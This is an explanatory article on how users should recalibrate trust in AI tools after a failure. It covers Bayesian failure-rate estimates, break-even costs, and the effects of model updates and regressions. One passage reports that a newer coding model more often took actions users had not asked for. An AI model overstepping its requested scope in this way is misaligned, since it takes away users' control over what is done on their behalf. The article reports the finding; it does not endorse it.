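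| Estimated failure rate | Expected 1%, weight of 100 uses | Expected 10%, weight of 10 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Just after it | 1.98% | 18.2% |
| After 9 clean uses | 1.82% | 10.0% |
| After 99 clean uses | 1.0% | 1.8% |

After a failure, the number of failure-free uses needed to return someone's estimate of the failure rate to its earlier level equals the ratio of good to bad evidence she had before the failure. If she expected a failure rate of p, that ratio is (1 − p) / p, however much past experience her estimate rested on. Someone whose estimate of 1% had the weight of 1,000 past uses would raise it only to 1.10% after a failure, but she would still need 99 failure-free uses to return to 1%.

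Slow recovery can therefore be correct, and a ten-trial experiment can't distinguish it from stubbornness. After ten trials without a failure, the user who expected a 1% failure rate should have lowered her estimate from 1.98% to 1.80%, regaining about 18% of her lost trust. A stubborn user who ignored those trials would still be at 1.98%, and no trust questionnaire could reliably detect such a small difference. To tell the two users apart, researchers would need many more trials or a system that people expect to fail more often.

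Fast recovery can be a mistake for the same reason. The pump in Lee and Moray's plant failed on two of 50 experimental trials, and at that rate it takes 24 clean trials to offset each failure. Yet their equation implies that operators regained more than nine-tenths of their lost trust after three clean trials. The operators may have had good reason to think that each fault was temporary, but if they didn't, their trust recovered too quickly.

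The calculation treats every use as an equally good test, which often overstates the evidence for reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how assuming that tests are independent may make reliability estimates for safety-critical software too optimistic. A user who suspects that her recent successes were all alike should therefore treat them as a smaller number of tests.

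### When the tool is still worth using

Whether to stop using a tool depends on what its failures cost. Suppose each use saves one minute and each failure costs 60. Using the tool pays if:

failure rate < minutes saved per use / minutes lost per failure = 1/60 = 1.67%

Before the failure, the user who expected a 1% failure rate gained an average of 0.4 minutes per use. At her new estimate of 1.98%, she would lose about 0.2 minutes per use, so she should stop using the tool if she considers only the next use. She would need 19 failure-free observations to bring her estimate down to the break-even rate of 2/120, or about 1.67%. By then she would have regained only 32% of her lost trust, so she can sensibly return to a tool she still trusts much less than before.

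If she has stopped using the tool, those 19 observations must come from somewhere else. She could run it on old tasks whose answers she knows, look for published tests on similar work, or ask colleagues for their results. The colleagues would have to count the tool's failures as well as its successes.

Two people can see the same failure and rightly make opposite choices. The user whose expectation had the weight of 1,000 past uses should carry on, because her estimated failure rate rises only to 1.10%. But if a failure loses 10,000 minutes, the break-even rate is 0.01%, and someone who expects a 1% failure rate should not rely on the tool even if it has never failed. After one failure, she would need 19,899 observations without another before it was worth using. Few people could collect that many themselves, so for dangerous systems they have to depend on records from many users or on formal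 testing.

People who consider only the next use can quit too soon, because each use also gives them information about how often the tool fails. The estimated failure rate of 1.98% is above the break-even rate of 1.67%, but it is an average over many possible rates, and there is about an even chance that the true rate is below break-even. Suppose the user has 1,000 tasks left and tries the tool on 100 of them, keeping it only if it fails no more than once. She will lose about 19 minutes on average during the trial, but she can expect to save about 114 minutes on the other 900 tasks. So she should give the tool another chance unless she has few tasks left or can't tolerate another failure.

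She could also use the tool and check its work. If a check takes half a minute and catches four out of five failures, she gains about a quarter of a minute per use even at a failure rate of 1.98%, not counting the time to redo the failures she catches. Each check also gives her another observation.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, and compares it with the penalty for the best strategy. By this standard, people can check a system too much as well as too little. A sceptical analyst who verifies every recommendation may be right to distrust the system but still be wasting time.

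### Distrust of an updated system

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI tools change often, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a new version of the model GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the company's coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work service kept the July version. Someone who had a bad experience with GPT-5.6 Sol in one product might avoid it in another product that runs a different version.

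After an update, past failures and successes are both weaker evidence, so a user should be quicker to trust the new version or to abandon it. Suppose the user whose estimated failure rate is 1.98% gives each use before the update a tenth of its former weight. Her estimate stays the same at first, but two failure-free observations now bring it below 1.67%, where she previously needed 19. If the new version fails on its first use, her estimate rises to 10.8%, compared with 2.9% if she had kept the full weight.

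Newer versions aren't always better. Aigazine, a news site, reports error rates from OpenAI's tests of three successive models on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. If an answer saves a user five minutes and a major error loses her 60, she breaks even when 8.3% of answers contain a major error.

| Model | Answers with a major error | Average effect per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7.3% | Saves 0.6 minutes |
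| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8% | Loses 0.3 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% | Saves 1.5 minutes |

On these figures, a user who gave up on GPT-5.1 made the right choice but would have been wrong to reject GPT-5.2 for the same reason. Someone who adopted GPT-5.1 because GPT-5 had worked well for her would also have been wrong. But the rates are averages over many subjects, so a user who asks mostly about tax law could have a very different experience.

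The size of an improvement also depends on which errors researchers count. The journalist Jay Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% in a separate set of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

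Developments Today's *A stronger model with an old problem still attached* reports that GPT-5.5 had leading accuracy on a test of factual knowledge but a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. A user who stopped trusting an earlier model because it confidently made things up would learn more from the hallucination rate than from the accuracy score.

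A new version can also be worse in a way that has little to do with accuracy. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for, although this remained rare. A programmer who distrusted GPT-5.5 because it overstepped in this way had no reason to trust GPT-5.6 more.

An update that improves average performance can still break something that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. In another test, an old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler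 monkey. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) finds similar losses when newer models judge whether documents match a search.

These losses matter most to people who have learned when to trust the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should consider how much an update disrupts what users know, as well as how much it improves performance. An analyst who knew which reports her old tool got wrong may do worse with a more accurate one until she learns its weaknesses.

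Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem when a new system replaces an old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate the highest failure rate an assessor should expect before testing the new system. If she knows the old system's failure rate, and c is her confidence that the new one is no worse, then:

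highest expected failure rate = 1 − (1 − old failure rate) × c

If the old system failed 1% of the time, and she is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the expected failure rate is at most 1.99%. This is above the break-even rate of 1.67%, so she would need to be about 99.3% confident to use the new system. This requirement is very strict because it assumes that a worse system would fail every time. If she could rule out a failure rate above 10%, about 93% confidence would be enough.

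Littlewood and colleagues also show that an assessor can be too optimistic even if she is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose she thinks the old system is equally likely to fail 0.1% of the time or 50% of the time, and the developers have reduced the worse possibility to 10% in the new system. Ten clean tests would lower the old system's expected failure rate to 0.15%, because they would almost rule out a failure rate of 50%. The same ten tests would leave the new system's expected failure rate at 2.7%, because a system that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

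After an update, a user should rerun the task that the system got wrong, to check whether her distrust is still justified. She should also rerun some tasks that it used to get right, to check whether she can still trust it with them.

### How to classify a case of distrust

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026, *CRiDiT*) built a chatbot that estimates a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on the same scale. It flags under-trust when the user's trust falls below the system's trustworthiness by more than a set amount. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, they found that their design was flawed because it started the trustworthiness estimate from a general benchmark score. They conclude that such a comparison should rest on evidence about the task itself.

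Even with that change, judging whether a user is being unreasonable also requires knowing what failure rate her own evidence supports.

| Someone who avoids a tool is | Failure rate her evidence supports | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly cautious | Above break-even | Above break-even |
| Reasonable, but losing out | Above break-even | Below break-even |
| Unreasonable, and losing out | Below break-even | Below break-even |
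| Unreasonable, but lucky | Below break-even | Above break-even |

To place someone in this table, researchers would need to ask how often she expected the tool to fail, how much experience she based that on, and how serious a failure would be for her. They should also ask what her distrust is based on. Paaßen and colleagues suggest judging distrust by what the person trusts instead. For example, a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience of the disease has a good reason if that experience is good.

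The most direct test is to show her the tool's new results on the task that went wrong. If she lowers her estimate of how often it fails by about as much as the results justify, she only lacked evidence, and her employer could have helped by providing it sooner. If her estimate doesn't change after hundreds of relevant successes, or if she refuses to look at results she could easily see, her distrust no longer depends on the tool's reliability.

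The driver whose car failed to detect a mattress has learned almost nothing about its obstacle detection from a month on clear roads, so she is right to keep watching the road. If she has also stopped using lane-keeping, which has worked on every trip, that is probably disuse. If the manufacturer updated the car and published convincing tests with objects in the lane, she would need a better reason than the mattress to keep doubting its obstacle detection.
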